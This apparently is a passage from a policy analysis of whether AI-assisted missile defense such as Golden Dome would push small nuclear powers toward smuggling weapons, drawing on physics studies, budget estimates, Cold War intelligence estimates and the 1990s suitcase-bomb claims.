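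Goldstein and Salib's own account of credibility suggests when that might happen. They point out that the United States couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Ukraine, because too little was at stake for Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike. By the same reasoning, a state might be believed if it faced conquest or annihilation and had nothing left to lose, but not over a border province or a trade demand. A rival with effective missile defense could therefore take what it wanted in small steps, none of them important enough for the state to accept its own destruction.

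Studies of nuclear winter mostly trace the cooling to soot from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place would burn far less. A rival's leaders might therefore decide that the explosions would not cause a nuclear winter, even if the state meant to carry out its threat.

Automation could make the threat more believable, since no one would have to decide to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib discuss "dead hand" systems that would launch a state's weapons unless someone regularly told them not to. They call such strategies "extraordinarily dangerous" because they would greatly raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. They describe these systems as something a desperate government might use, and do not recommend them.

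### Choices made while missiles still worked

All the choices described so far came from states whose missiles could still reach the United States. Russia didn't need Poseidon to retaliate in 2018, and it doesn't now, so it could spend years developing the torpedo. China could enlarge its missile force because more missiles still meant more warheads landing. States that had better options chose them, and like North Korea's choices in 2002, this is weak evidence of what a state would do if all its missiles had become useless.

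A small nuclear power would have fewer alternatives to smuggling. In 2022 CNAS projected that North Korea, starting from 40 warheads in 2021, would have 58 by 2030 if it added two a year, 94 if it added six and 148 if it added twelve. The current estimate of about 60 lies between the two slower paths. If none were lost to a first strike, a defense that stopped 90% of warheads would let through about 15 of 148. One that stopped 99% would let through about 1.5 of 148, or 0.6 of 58.

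So building more missiles would still help North Korea against a good shield but not against an excellent one, where the hypothetical hidden weapon, worth 0.3 of a warhead, starts to matter. North Korea would struggle to copy Russia's other responses to missile defense quickly. Russia tested Burevestnik for about nine years before it made one successful long flight, and the Poseidon underwater drone is still not on patrol 11 years after Lewis wrote about it. A stockpile of 60 warheads would also be too small to make a convincing threat of nuclear winter.

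For such a state, a poor deterrent may be better than none. The four requirements would still apply, though, and control might be the hardest for this kind of government to meet. Rulers who fear their own officers have reason to keep nuclear weapons close, as Xi seems to do. To hide one abroad, they would have to trust it to a handful of people beyond their reach, when the rival's missile defense had left them with almost nothing to fall back on if those people failed.

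## The view that missile defense will not become effective enough

Missile defense would give a small nuclear power such as North Korea a new reason to consider smuggling a weapon only if it stopped nearly all of that country's missiles, and many physicists doubt that it ever will. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see "no prospect" of a defense against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades without showing that any system could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Lamb chaired and Grego co-chaired the American Physical Society's study of missile defense, so their articles and the study reflect one group's judgment. Analysts using a different model have reached similar numbers.

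### Hitting a warhead in space

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. During this boost phase it is bright, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads. In the midcourse phase the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and in the terminal phase they fall through the atmosphere in about a minute. Terminal interceptors have to be based close to the target, so they can protect a city or a command post but not a whole country.

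The United States relies on midcourse interception. Its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers into the warhead and destroys it on impact. The warhead's long coast through space gives the defense time for more than one attempt, but it also helps the attacker, because there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. Metal-coated balloons and discarded rocket parts therefore keep pace with the warhead. The warhead is about a meter long and appears as a point to the kill vehicle's sensors until the last few seconds.

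The American Physical Society expected the defense to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four each, 44 interceptors can engage 11 objects, so one warhead and ten convincing decoys could use them all up. North Korea has not shown such decoys on a long-range missile, though American intelligence thinks it has probably developed some countermeasures.

Since 1999 the system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, and the Pentagon has consistently rated the tests low in realism. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference.

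The best recent evidence from war concerns shorter-range missiles. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel after warning of the attack. About half failed on their own, and American and Israeli defenses seem to have stopped 60% to 80% of the rest. That was good enough against conventional warheads aimed mostly at air bases. But if a defense stopped 80% of 30 nuclear warheads, six would still land. Warheads from intercontinental missiles also travel more than twice as fast as Iran's did.

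### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

Boost-phase interception avoids most of the decoy problem but leaves very little time. The physicists allowed 30 seconds for sensors to detect the launch of a solid-fuel missile, since clouds can hide it until it has climbed several kilometers, and 15 more to work out its course. They assumed that an interceptor had to reach North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 within 165 seconds of the missile's launch. That leaves the interceptor two minutes to fly, enough to cover less than 500 km at 4 km per second. They found no safe place on land, at sea or in the air from which even a faster interceptor could protect the northeastern United States.

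Interceptors in orbit can pass over any launch site, but most are out of reach at any given moment, so the defense needs a great many to keep one in range. The American Physical Society estimated how many it would need against two North Korean missiles, the slow-burning, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the Hwasong-18.

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
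|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel missiles launched together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel missiles launched together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works, that one is enough for each missile, and that the defense is not meant to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the coasts and the Midwest.

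An attacker can launch a salvo for much less than the defender must spend to stop it. A constellation built to stop one missile may have only one interceptor in range, so if ten missiles launch together from the same area, nine could get through. Stopping all ten takes ten times as many satellites. If the launches were more than about 200 seconds apart, new interceptors would have moved into range, and the defense could treat each missile as a single launch.

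Taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire also cuts the interceptor's flight to a Hwasong-18 from 120 seconds to 90. In three-quarters of the time, it can reach at most 56% of the area it otherwise could, and in practice less, because it needs time to accelerate.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) uses a 1990 model by Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two supporters of space-based interceptors, to estimate how many interceptors would be needed to have one in range of each missile in China's densest silo field. The estimate is several thousand on the most generous assumptions and tens of thousands on less generous ones. It depends heavily on how long the missiles burn. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that a rival could build a missile that finished burning in 100 seconds if it accepted a smaller payload. Even if the defense reacted instantly,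 an interceptor moving at 4 km per second could travel only 400 km in that time.

Slow-burning missiles are easier targets. Stein and colleagues estimated that about $4 billion would buy a constellation with two interceptors for each missile in Russia's larger planned field of Sarmats. But they assumed each interceptor would cost an improbably low $1.3 million and counted a hit as a success even if most of the missile's warheads had already separated.

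### Where Golden Dome stands

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a defense against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In May 2025, he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs the program, has since described a narrower start. In September 2026 he set out two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against an attack by a rogue state and against decapitation, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would rely on new technologies, including directed-energy weapons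 such as lasers.

The first stage should worry Russia and China less than Trump's order did. Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack helps the United States retaliate, but it doesn't stop anyone else from retaliating. The defense against rogue states mainly threatens North Korea, and even stopping North Korea's missiles is difficult. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles with several warheads each.

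Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has kept its design largely secret and refused CBO's requests for briefings, so CBO priced its own design.

Space-based interceptors account for about 60% of CBO's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each, enough to take two shots at each of ten missiles launched together. Drag from the upper atmosphere would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the Pentagon would need roughly 30,000 over 20 years. Cheaper rockets would hardly reduce the cost of this layer, because launches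 account for less than 5% of it.

CBO's constellation is about half the size of the one the physicists thought necessary against ten solid-fuel missiles, though it allows two shots at each missile. Stein and colleagues think CBO assumed that interceptors could launch about 15 seconds after the missile, compared with the physicists' 45. CBO also warned, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system, and that the ability to "fully engage" a smaller attack did not mean the system would defeat it.

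Military leaders are more hopeful. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said in 2025 that he was "pretty convinced" that American industry would solve the technical problems. The old objection that space-based defense needs too many satellites has weakened, since SpaceX's Starlink network alone now has more than 10,000. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests of space-based interceptor technology, which included moving data from sensors to interceptors and running the spacecraft's engines. Flight tests begin in 2027, when the companies will have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is easier than hitting a missile.

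Funding is also in doubt. Trump asked for about $18 billion more for Golden Dome through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that the money was unlikely to come. The second stage's lasers may also arrive late, at least for stopping long-range missiles. The American Physical Society reported wide agreement that lasers able to stop these missiles in the boost phase would not be feasible within 15 years. Such lasers would need about 3 megawatts of power, and the US Army is still trying to develop lasers a tenth as powerful.

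### What AI would do in it

Commanders have described AI's role in Golden Dome as speeding up decisions. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for it in command and control, the network that turns sensor data into orders to fire. Guetlein has called command and control the program's "secret sauce".

The boost-phase estimates indicate how much that speed could help. Before an interceptor can leave, detecting the missile takes 30 seconds and calculation takes another 15. Detection time depends on sensors and the weather, but faster software could shorten the calculation. Eliminating the calculation time entirely would give the interceptor 135 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18 instead of 120, and the constellation could shrink by roughly a fifth.

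Removing the 30 seconds allowed for a decision shrinks the constellation far more, from 36,000 interceptors to 16,000 for ten solid-fuel missiles. A government could do this without AI if it were willing to let a computer fire without waiting for a person. AI could make such a system less likely to fire by mistake, which might make governments more willing to accept it. Stein and colleagues warned that a system built to react in 15 seconds might attack a peaceful space launch. The American Physical Society thought that machine learning and better sensors might provide more time, but nobody had worked out how much.

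In the midcourse phase, AI could in principle compare radar and infrared data on every object and pick out the warhead. But it would need good examples to learn from, and the defense is unlikely to have detailed information about a rival's decoys before a war. The rival could also change its decoys. Better software may therefore help most against decoys that the defense has watched in flight tests.

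### The cost-exchange argument

The bolder claim is that AI could make interceptors cheap. Pimpale described this using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for each of the attacker's dollars, and the attacker can win by building more missiles. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the defender spends only 10 cents for each dollar, and adding missiles becomes a losing strategy.

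Pimpale thinks AI could reverse the cost ratio between interceptors and missiles by the mid-2030s by automating most of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. In his example, interceptors would have to become a hundred times cheaper, but he forecasts only that costs could fall by a factor of ten. That would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

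Even the tenfold fall would require very large savings from AI. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still spend 31% to 51% of what they spend now, mostly on producing and launching what they sell. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut these remaining costs by about 70% to 80%.

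Pimpale answers that engineering and testing also account for much of the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Satellite costs have already fallen on this scale. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compared Iridium communications satellites, which cost about $50 million each to build around 2000, with Starlink satellites at about $250,000. They trace this 200-fold fall largely to better electronics, batteries and solar cells. But the American Physical Society found no case of the Pentagon achieving such savings on a whole system.

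The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for one missile. The next table uses published prices instead: $20 million for a missile, which the physicists based on the American Minuteman III; $70 million for a current ground-based interceptor; and CBO's $22 million for an interceptor satellite. It assumes four ground-based interceptors for each object and 780 satellites for each missile, which is CBO's 7,800 divided by ten.

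| What the defense must buy to stop one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio at today's prices | If interceptors cost a tenth as much | If they cost a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ground-based interceptors (one warhead, no decoys) | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 40 ground-based interceptors (one warhead, nine convincing decoys) | 140 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 780 interceptor satellites | 860 | 86 | 8.6 |

A hundredfold fall in price would therefore make midcourse interception much cheaper than the missile it stops, if the missile carries no decoys. Nine good decoys would bring the two sides' costs close to even again, and space-based interceptors would still cost the defender more than eight times what the missile cost the attacker. The last row agrees with the American Physical Society's estimate that countering one added missile with a space-based defense would cost about 1,000 times as much as the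 missile.

That row is somewhat unfair to the defense, because it applies only to missiles launched together from one area. The same satellites would also cover missiles launched elsewhere or several minutes later. A state that had just suffered a first strike might also have trouble organizing a large salvo. But satellites have to be replaced every five years, and a rival can attack them. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, which estimated that small anti-satellite missiles would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over interceptor satellites that could not defend themselves.

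A rich country can also afford to spend much more on defense than a poor one spends on missiles. At $1.3 million each, the lowest price that Stein and colleagues found, CBO's 7,800 satellites would cost about $10 billion, excluding launch. That is 50 times the price of ten missiles, but less than Trump requested for Golden Dome in a single year. North Korea's supply of warheads also limits how quickly it can add nuclear-armed missiles, whatever the rockets cost.

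Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same because the rival lacks comparable AI. If both sides had the same tools, missiles and decoys would become cheaper along with interceptors, and the cost ratio might barely change. The assumption fits North Korea best and China, which has its own AI industry, worst.

The physicists' case is therefore strongest for the next decade or so and for the arsenals of large nuclear powers. It is weaker for later decades and small arsenals, because they assessed known kinds of interceptor and did not consider what would happen if engineering became cheap. Pimpale does consider this, but he offers no design for a defense that could tell warheads from decoys, and lower prices alone would not solve that problem.

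### Why rivals may react before the defense works

Military planners tend to assume the worst about a rival's future defenses, and Golden Dome gives them more reason than usual to do so. In their November 2026 article, Lamb and Grego argued that Golden Dome's vast budget and stated aim of stopping every kind of missile would provoke rivals even if the system never worked.

Secrecy makes this harder to correct. If the Pentagon won't brief Congress's budget analysts, Russian and Chinese planners have even less information. They can see that Trump's order describes a shield against their countries and that Guetlein's first stage does not, and they have to decide which one to plan for.

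Pimpale disagrees with the physicists about whether missile defense could work, but he expects rivals to react before anyone has built it. If major powers come to believe that AI could weaken their nuclear deterrents, he expects them to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launching missiles on warning, shorten the time for decisions, and target one another's AI and semiconductor industries. Russia and China have so far responded to the prospect of better defenses with more warheads and new delivery systems.

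While missile defense is incomplete, a state still has better options than smuggling a nuclear weapon. Smuggling would become more attractive if leaders believed that their missiles would soon be useless, and they could believe this before it was true. A few successful interceptor tests, or an exaggerated estimate of how quickly AI was cutting the cost of defense, might convince a small nuclear power of this.

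## Cold War estimates and the suitcase-bomb scare

In 1968 American intelligence analysts considered whether China might hide a nuclear weapon on American soil, and they judged it unlikely. China had nuclear weapons but no way to deliver them to the United States, and Washington had just announced a missile defense meant mainly to stop the missiles China was developing. Effective missile defense would put a small nuclear power in a similar position. American intelligence agencies wrote at least six estimates on smuggled weapons between 1951 and 1970, including this one. The subject came back in 1997, when a Russian general claimed that dozens of portable nuclear weapons had gone missing, but by then people mostly feared terrorists rather than states.

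### The estimates from 1951 to 1963

Concern about smuggled atomic bombs is almost as old as the bomb itself. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first one, was discussing bombs hidden in the cellars of Washington before any country besides the United States had one, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb*. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the Truman administration asked experts from the national laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to report on the threat.

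The first National Intelligence Estimate on the subject followed in August 1951. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, describes it as a study of U.S. vulnerability to a secret Soviet attack before war had formally begun. The Soviet Union then had no long-range missiles, and its bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way flights, so a smuggled bomb might have added a good deal to what a Soviet attack could do.

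The agencies returned to the subject in a special CIA estimate in 1955 and again in May 1960. By then the Soviet Union had tested intercontinental missiles, and the analysts wrote that a clandestine attack "would be most unlikely" unless Soviet leaders had deliberately decided to start a general war. Official concern had eased as Soviet missiles improved, as one would expect if states smuggle weapons only when they lack better ways to deliver them. But these were American analysts' judgments about Soviet motives, and they had little direct evidence.

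Another estimate followed in March 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1968) complained to McNamara that it omitted China. The omission was reasonable, because China did not test a nuclear weapon until October 1964.

### Why the question came back

McNamara announced the missile defense in the September 1967 speech that set out his idea of mutual deterrence. He had long resisted a large system aimed at Soviet missiles. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he and his allies in the government came to accept a limited system aimed mainly at China, although officials generally agreed that a Chinese nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal.

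Two months after the speech, the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote to the Joint Chiefs about the possible smuggling of nuclear weapons into the United States. He was concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons, and about China's in particular. In January 1968 the Joint Chiefs asked for a new estimate. Their memorandum doesn't mention missile defense, so the timing may be a coincidence, but the analysts who answered the request did connect smuggling to missile defense.

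### The judgment of 1968

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the declassified version of National Intelligence Estimate 4-68, dated June 1968. The CIA, the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to the estimate. The FBI's representative abstained because the subject was outside his jurisdiction.

The analysts first noted that American security measures, an informer, a defector or an accident might expose even careful smugglers. Foreign leaders would almost certainly expect the United States to treat a discovered weapon as a warlike act, and possibly as a reason for war. The analysts therefore thought that supporting an attack on the United States or deterring an American attack could justify smuggling in a weapon, but that "smaller stakes would not be worth the risk."

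The analysts quickly ruled out most countries. Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and India, Israel and Sweden might build them, but the analysts could not foresee a change in the world radical enough to give any of the five a motive. That left the Soviet Union and China.

The Soviet Union could already retaliate after any American attack, so it did not need a hidden deterrent. A few smuggled weapons could at most have supported a Soviet first strike by delaying or weakening the American response, and Soviet leaders would have known that even a weakened response would do unacceptable damage. Timing made the idea even less attractive. If Soviet leaders decided to strike because they thought an American attack was imminent, they would have no time to bring weapons in, so they would have to keep them in the United States indefinitely beforehand. If they planned a surprise attack during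 a calm period, they could bring the weapons in shortly before it, but a single discovery would ruin the surprise and might lead the United States to strike first. The analysts called the advantage "marginal" and considered an attempt unlikely.

China's position was very different. The analysts expected it to have long-range missiles several years later, and thought its leaders might fear that American interceptors would make those missiles largely useless by then. In that case, China might see some advantage in hidden nuclear weapons as a deterrent to an attack that gravely threatened it.

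The analysts then explained why China probably wouldn't try. Weapons that Washington didn't know about would not affect its decisions, and the risk of discovery would be "an ever-present, continuing danger" to China. If China announced them, the United States would begin an intensive search. It might dismiss the announcement as a bluff, or it might treat it as a cause for war, protect its people as well as it could, and launch a devastating nuclear attack. The analysts could imagine a Chinese government willing to run that risk, but thought it unlikely.

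They also considered whether a third country such as Cuba might help the Soviet Union or China. They doubted that either would ask, and expected that any government asked would refuse to risk its survival for another country's policy.

Any state that tried to deter with a hidden weapon would face the same problem as China, because better evidence that the weapon was real would make its threat look less like a bluff but also make war more likely. The analysts did not rule out that a rival convinced of the danger would back down rather than attack, but they thought Chinese leaders could not count on it.

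### How far to trust it

The estimate addresses the right question, but its argument rests on what sensible leaders would do. The analysts wrote "if" the Soviets or Chinese had considered smuggling a weapon, and the released text cites no report that either had. They also looked only a few years ahead. The government still withholds three lines from the passage on China's disadvantages.

The same agencies had made a similar judgment six years earlier and been wrong. In September 1962 they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would be a much bigger risk than Soviet leaders usually took. The first missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed them in October.

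The Cuban crisis also supports part of the 1968 argument. Khrushchev had intended to reveal the missiles once they were ready, which suggests that he, too, thought a weapon was useful only if the adversary knew about it, but the United States photographed them before he could. About a week later, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles.

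China offers a better test, because it had no long-range missile for more than a decade after the estimate. It first tested one over its full range in 1980 and deployed a few in the following years. No public evidence suggests that it hid a nuclear weapon in the United States in the meantime, so it seems to have waited for its missiles instead.

China had good reasons to wait for long-range missiles, but a future state in the same position might not. The American missile defense that China supposedly feared never appeared. President Nixon redirected the program in 1969 mainly toward protecting American missile silos, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed in 1972. Nixon also visited Beijing that year, and China came to see the Soviet Union as its more dangerous enemy. If American interceptors had worked and relations had stayed hostile, China would have had much less reason to wait.

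### A weapon made to look Soviet

The agencies returned to the subject in July 1970. According to Richelson, they discussed the possibility that China would smuggle in a nuclear weapon built to look Soviet, in order to provoke a crisis or war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They had left this motive out in 1968. Strategists call a war that a third party sets off between two other states a catalytic war. Novels and films of the period had already used the idea. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, which may have made the idea seem less far-fetched to intelligence analysts.

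Such a plot would not have needed to meet the conditions for deterrence, because China would have wanted the United States to fear the Soviet Union instead of China. Missile defense would also have been irrelevant, since China could have gained from a war between its two enemies whether or not its own missiles worked. The plot would have depended entirely on Americans blaming the Soviet Union, and China would have faced both superpowers if the Americans had found out.

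Congress also took an interest. The CIA's record of *The Clandestine Introduction of Nuclear Weapons into the US* (1970) includes receipts for copies sent to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, including one for a Senate subcommittee on military preparedness.

After 1970, most of the threats officials handled came from private citizens. In May 1974 somebody demanded $200,000 from the FBI and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston. The government then created a permanent team to search for hidden nuclear weapons. Between 1974 and 1996 the team assessed more than 100 threats and incidents, and sent people out for only about a dozen of them. In 1975 an extortionist said he had hidden a nuclear device on an oil company's property in the Los Angeles area. The team found nothing, and he went to prison. None of the cases Richelson describes involved a nuclear weapon planted by a foreign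 government.

### The portable weapons that existed

Both superpowers prepared to carry small nuclear weapons into enemy territory by hand in a war. The United States built portable demolition weapons for its special forces. Michael Vickers, later the Pentagon's top intelligence official, has said he trained as a Green Beret to carry one into Soviet-allied countries in Eastern Europe. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Suitcase nukes*, the United States never used these weapons, which now survive only in a museum, without their explosive parts.

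The Soviet Union had about 700 nuclear mines, mostly along its border with China. Army engineers would have used them to block an invading force. After the superpowers agreed in 1991 to withdraw many of their short-range nuclear weapons, Russia moved the mines into central storage. By the early 2000s it said it had almost finished destroying them.

Soviet special forces may also have had a portable weapon like the American one, but this is less certain. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, examined the public evidence in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suitcase Nukes* (2002). He thought there were good grounds to believe such weapons existed, partly because Soviet designers often copied American ones, but he did not consider this established. He also found the word "suitcase" misleading, since the weapons would have been too heavy to carry like luggage.

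These programs show that governments were willing to plan covert delivery, but the weapons were meant for soldiers to use during a war or just before one. The owner would have kept them under guard at home until then, which avoids most of the problems of leaving a weapon hidden in a rival's country for decades.

### Lebed's missing bombs

Alexander Lebed, a retired general, was secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996. He later said he had received information that separatists in Chechnya had small nuclear weapons, and that he had set up a commission under his assistant, Vladimir Denisov, to investigate. In May 1997 he told a visiting US congressional delegation that some portable weapons might be missing. In September he repeated the claim on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, and it became world news.

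The numbers kept changing, and people who should have known contradicted one another.

| Who | How many portable weapons there were | How many were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lebed, describing the commission's findings | 132 | 84 |
| Lebed on *60 Minutes* | 250 | More than 100 |
| Lebed, later | Between 100 and 500, probably close to 100 | Not clear |
| Denisov, who led the commission | No figure | None known in Russia, but he couldn't vouch for other former Soviet republics |
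| Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to President Yeltsin | 700 | Possibly some |
| Russia's atomic energy ministry | None | None |

Lebed's last estimate of the total number of suitcase bombs was about the same as the number he had told television viewers were missing. He also eventually said that the Chechnya story that had prompted the investigation was false.

Denisov's account was much milder than Lebed's. His group disbanded before finishing its work, and nobody outside it knows whether its members counted weapons or only read records. A weapon missing from the records might have been stolen, destroyed, or listed elsewhere.

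Yablokov gave the claim more weight, because he was a respected scientist and said he had spoken to people who built the weapons. He said the defense ministry had no record of them because they had belonged to the KGB, the Soviet security service. He repeated this in October 1997 at a congressional hearing on nuclear terrorism. Sokov doubted it, because the defense ministry was supposed to have custody of every Soviet nuclear weapon and officials could have checked its records against those of the factories. Yablokov's figure of 700 was also the number of nuclear mines, so he may have confused two kinds of weapon.

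Russian officials first ridiculed the story, and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin called it "absolute stupidity". Some then undermined their own denials. The atomic energy ministry's press secretary said that the Soviet Union, like the United States, had made very small nuclear weapons. Another official said that the weapons had never existed but would have been expensive to maintain if they had. General Igor Valynkin, who ran the defense ministry department in charge of nuclear weapons, later said that Russia had destroyed all the weapons of one type that Lebed had named. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that officials had denied having nuclear "suitcases" without necessarily denying that they had other small weapons.

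Everyone involved had a motive for what they said. Lebed was running for governor of a Siberian region and was a possible presidential candidate. Yablokov had long campaigned against the atomic energy ministry. Officials would probably have denied a loss whether or not one had happened. Sokov concluded that no source in the affair was entirely reliable.

Lebed claimed that Russia had lost weapons. Stanislav Lunev, a defector who had been an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, went further. He said that the Soviet services had hidden weapons in many countries, and suggested that portable nuclear weapons might already be in the United States for use in a war. Law enforcement officers searched places he had identified and found no caches of any kind. Curt Weldon, a congressman who took Lunev's claims seriously, acknowledged that the FBI thought Lunev had exaggerated.

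### Why the weapons were probably not lost

Sokov considered three ways portable weapons might have gone missing. They might have been left in another republic when the Soviet Union broke up, assembled there from leftover parts, or stolen inside Russia.

He thought the first of these was unlikely. Moscow had removed its short-range nuclear weapons from most of the republics by early 1991, before the Soviet Union collapsed, and had chosen the troops who guarded them for loyalty. In Azerbaijan, protesters blocked a runway to stop the weapons from leaving, and soldiers fired warning shots to clear it. Ukraine was the most worrying case, because officers at some storage sites swore allegiance to the new state while the weapons were still there. But Russia and Ukraine distrusted each other so much that they agreed to check each warhead's serial number against the records in Moscow, which made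 the accounting for weapons in Ukraine better than elsewhere.

He found assembly outside Russia least plausible, since every Soviet nuclear weapons factory was in Russia. He worried more about theft inside Russia. In the early 1990s the military was moving thousands of warheads into crowded depots while its officers' living standards collapsed, and he was not confident that anyone would have noticed a theft.

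Stolen weapons would probably not have worked for long. Valynkin said that small nuclear weapons needed new components every few months, and other accounts put the interval at six months. Weapons stolen in the early 1990s would therefore have missed as many as 20 services by 2002. Sokov thought the weapons would produce a far smaller explosion than designed, or none. Most of them probably also had locks to prevent unauthorized use.

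Valynkin was trying to reassure the public, so he had reason to emphasize the short service life. Sokov still found the claim believable because other Soviet warheads also seemed to need frequent servicing. He took it as the most direct sign that portable weapons had existed, since such a short service life would have made no sense for a stationary mine.

A government that hid its own weapon, unlike a thief, would have the codes and could make spare parts, but it would still have to send people to service the weapon or let it decay. Servicing it every six months would take 20 visits in ten years and 60 in thirty. If each visit had a 1% chance of exposing the weapon (an invented figure), the chance of exposure would be 18% after ten years and 45% after thirty, without counting searches or defectors. A weapon that needed less upkeep would be easier to keep hidden.

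### How the story survived

Governments and journalists kept bringing up the supposedly missing weapons long after Lebed's account had been discredited. In 1998 an Arabic newspaper in London reported that Chechens had obtained about 20 nuclear weapons for Osama bin Laden in return for $30 million and two tons of opium. *Suitcase Nukes* (Sokov, 2004) recounts that another London newspaper reported in February 2004 that al-Qaeda had bought nuclear weapons from Ukraine in 1998 with the help of a scientist named Viktor. News organizations immediately linked this report to the hundred weapons Lebed had said were missing. Nobody produced a weapon or any other physical evidence for either story.

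According to ABC News' *Suitcase nukes closer to fiction than reality*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had warned Americans about suitcase bombs by 2007, but government experts said the threat got far more attention than it deserved. They did not rule out that such weapons had once existed. Vahid Majidi, who led the FBI's work on weapons of mass destruction, went further, saying, "No one has been able to truly identify the existence of these devices" (quoted in Lewis 2007, *Suitcase Nukes*).

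Two episodes before the suitcase-bomb scare show how people react to claims about hidden nuclear material. In 1993 Chechnya's president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, told the American government that he had Soviet nuclear weapons. He couldn't support the claim, and it gained him nothing. In 1995, during the war with Russia, Chechen fighters told Russian television journalists where to find a container of radioactive material in a Moscow park. The journalists found it, which showed that the threat was not a bluff, but the fighters had to give up the container to prove this.

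Neither case involved an established nuclear power. If Russia or China claimed to have hidden a weapon abroad, the claim would be harder to dismiss than Dudayev's because both countries are known to have nuclear weapons.

### What the lack of evidence is worth

No public evidence shows that any state has ever hidden a nuclear weapon in a rival's territory. Sokov thought the strongest reason to doubt that terrorists had portable weapons was that no group had used one or credibly threatened to, even during two wars in Chechnya. This reasoning works for terrorists because they would want to use a weapon or at least boast of it, but a government that kept a hidden weapon as a secret reserve would want to stay silent.

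There is better evidence for the Soviet Union. Vasili Mitrokhin, a former KGB archivist, brought a large collection of notes on the agency's operations to Britain in 1992. Some described booby-trapped caches that the KGB had buried in Western Europe. Swiss authorities found one in a wood, and it exploded when they sprayed it with water. The KGB had therefore hidden equipment abroad for years without being caught, and Mitrokhin's notes were accurate enough for others to find it. Nobody has reported a nuclear weapon in any of the caches. But the notes covered the KGB, and Sokov thought the military's special forces were the more likely users of portable nuclear weapons.

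China and North Korea have had no state collapse and no comparable leak from their archives, so hearing nothing about nuclear weapons hidden abroad is weaker evidence that they have none there. In a hypothetical example, an analyst initially sees a 10% chance that a state has hidden a nuclear weapon abroad. If such a secret had a 70% chance of coming out by now, hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to about 3%. If it had only a 20% chance of coming out, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

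A government that found a foreign nuclear weapon might also have kept quiet to avoid a crisis. The secret would have been hard to keep for decades because so many police officers, scientists and officials would have known it, and the United States has since released much of its secret analysis of the danger. But the released estimates come from years when analysts were guessing at other governments' intentions, and apart from the broader missile estimates of 1999 and 2001, none is later than 1970.

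## Whether a smuggled weapon would be found

AI good enough to stop nearly every missile might also be good enough to find a smuggled bomb. If so, a state whose missiles could no longer get through would gain little by turning to smuggling.

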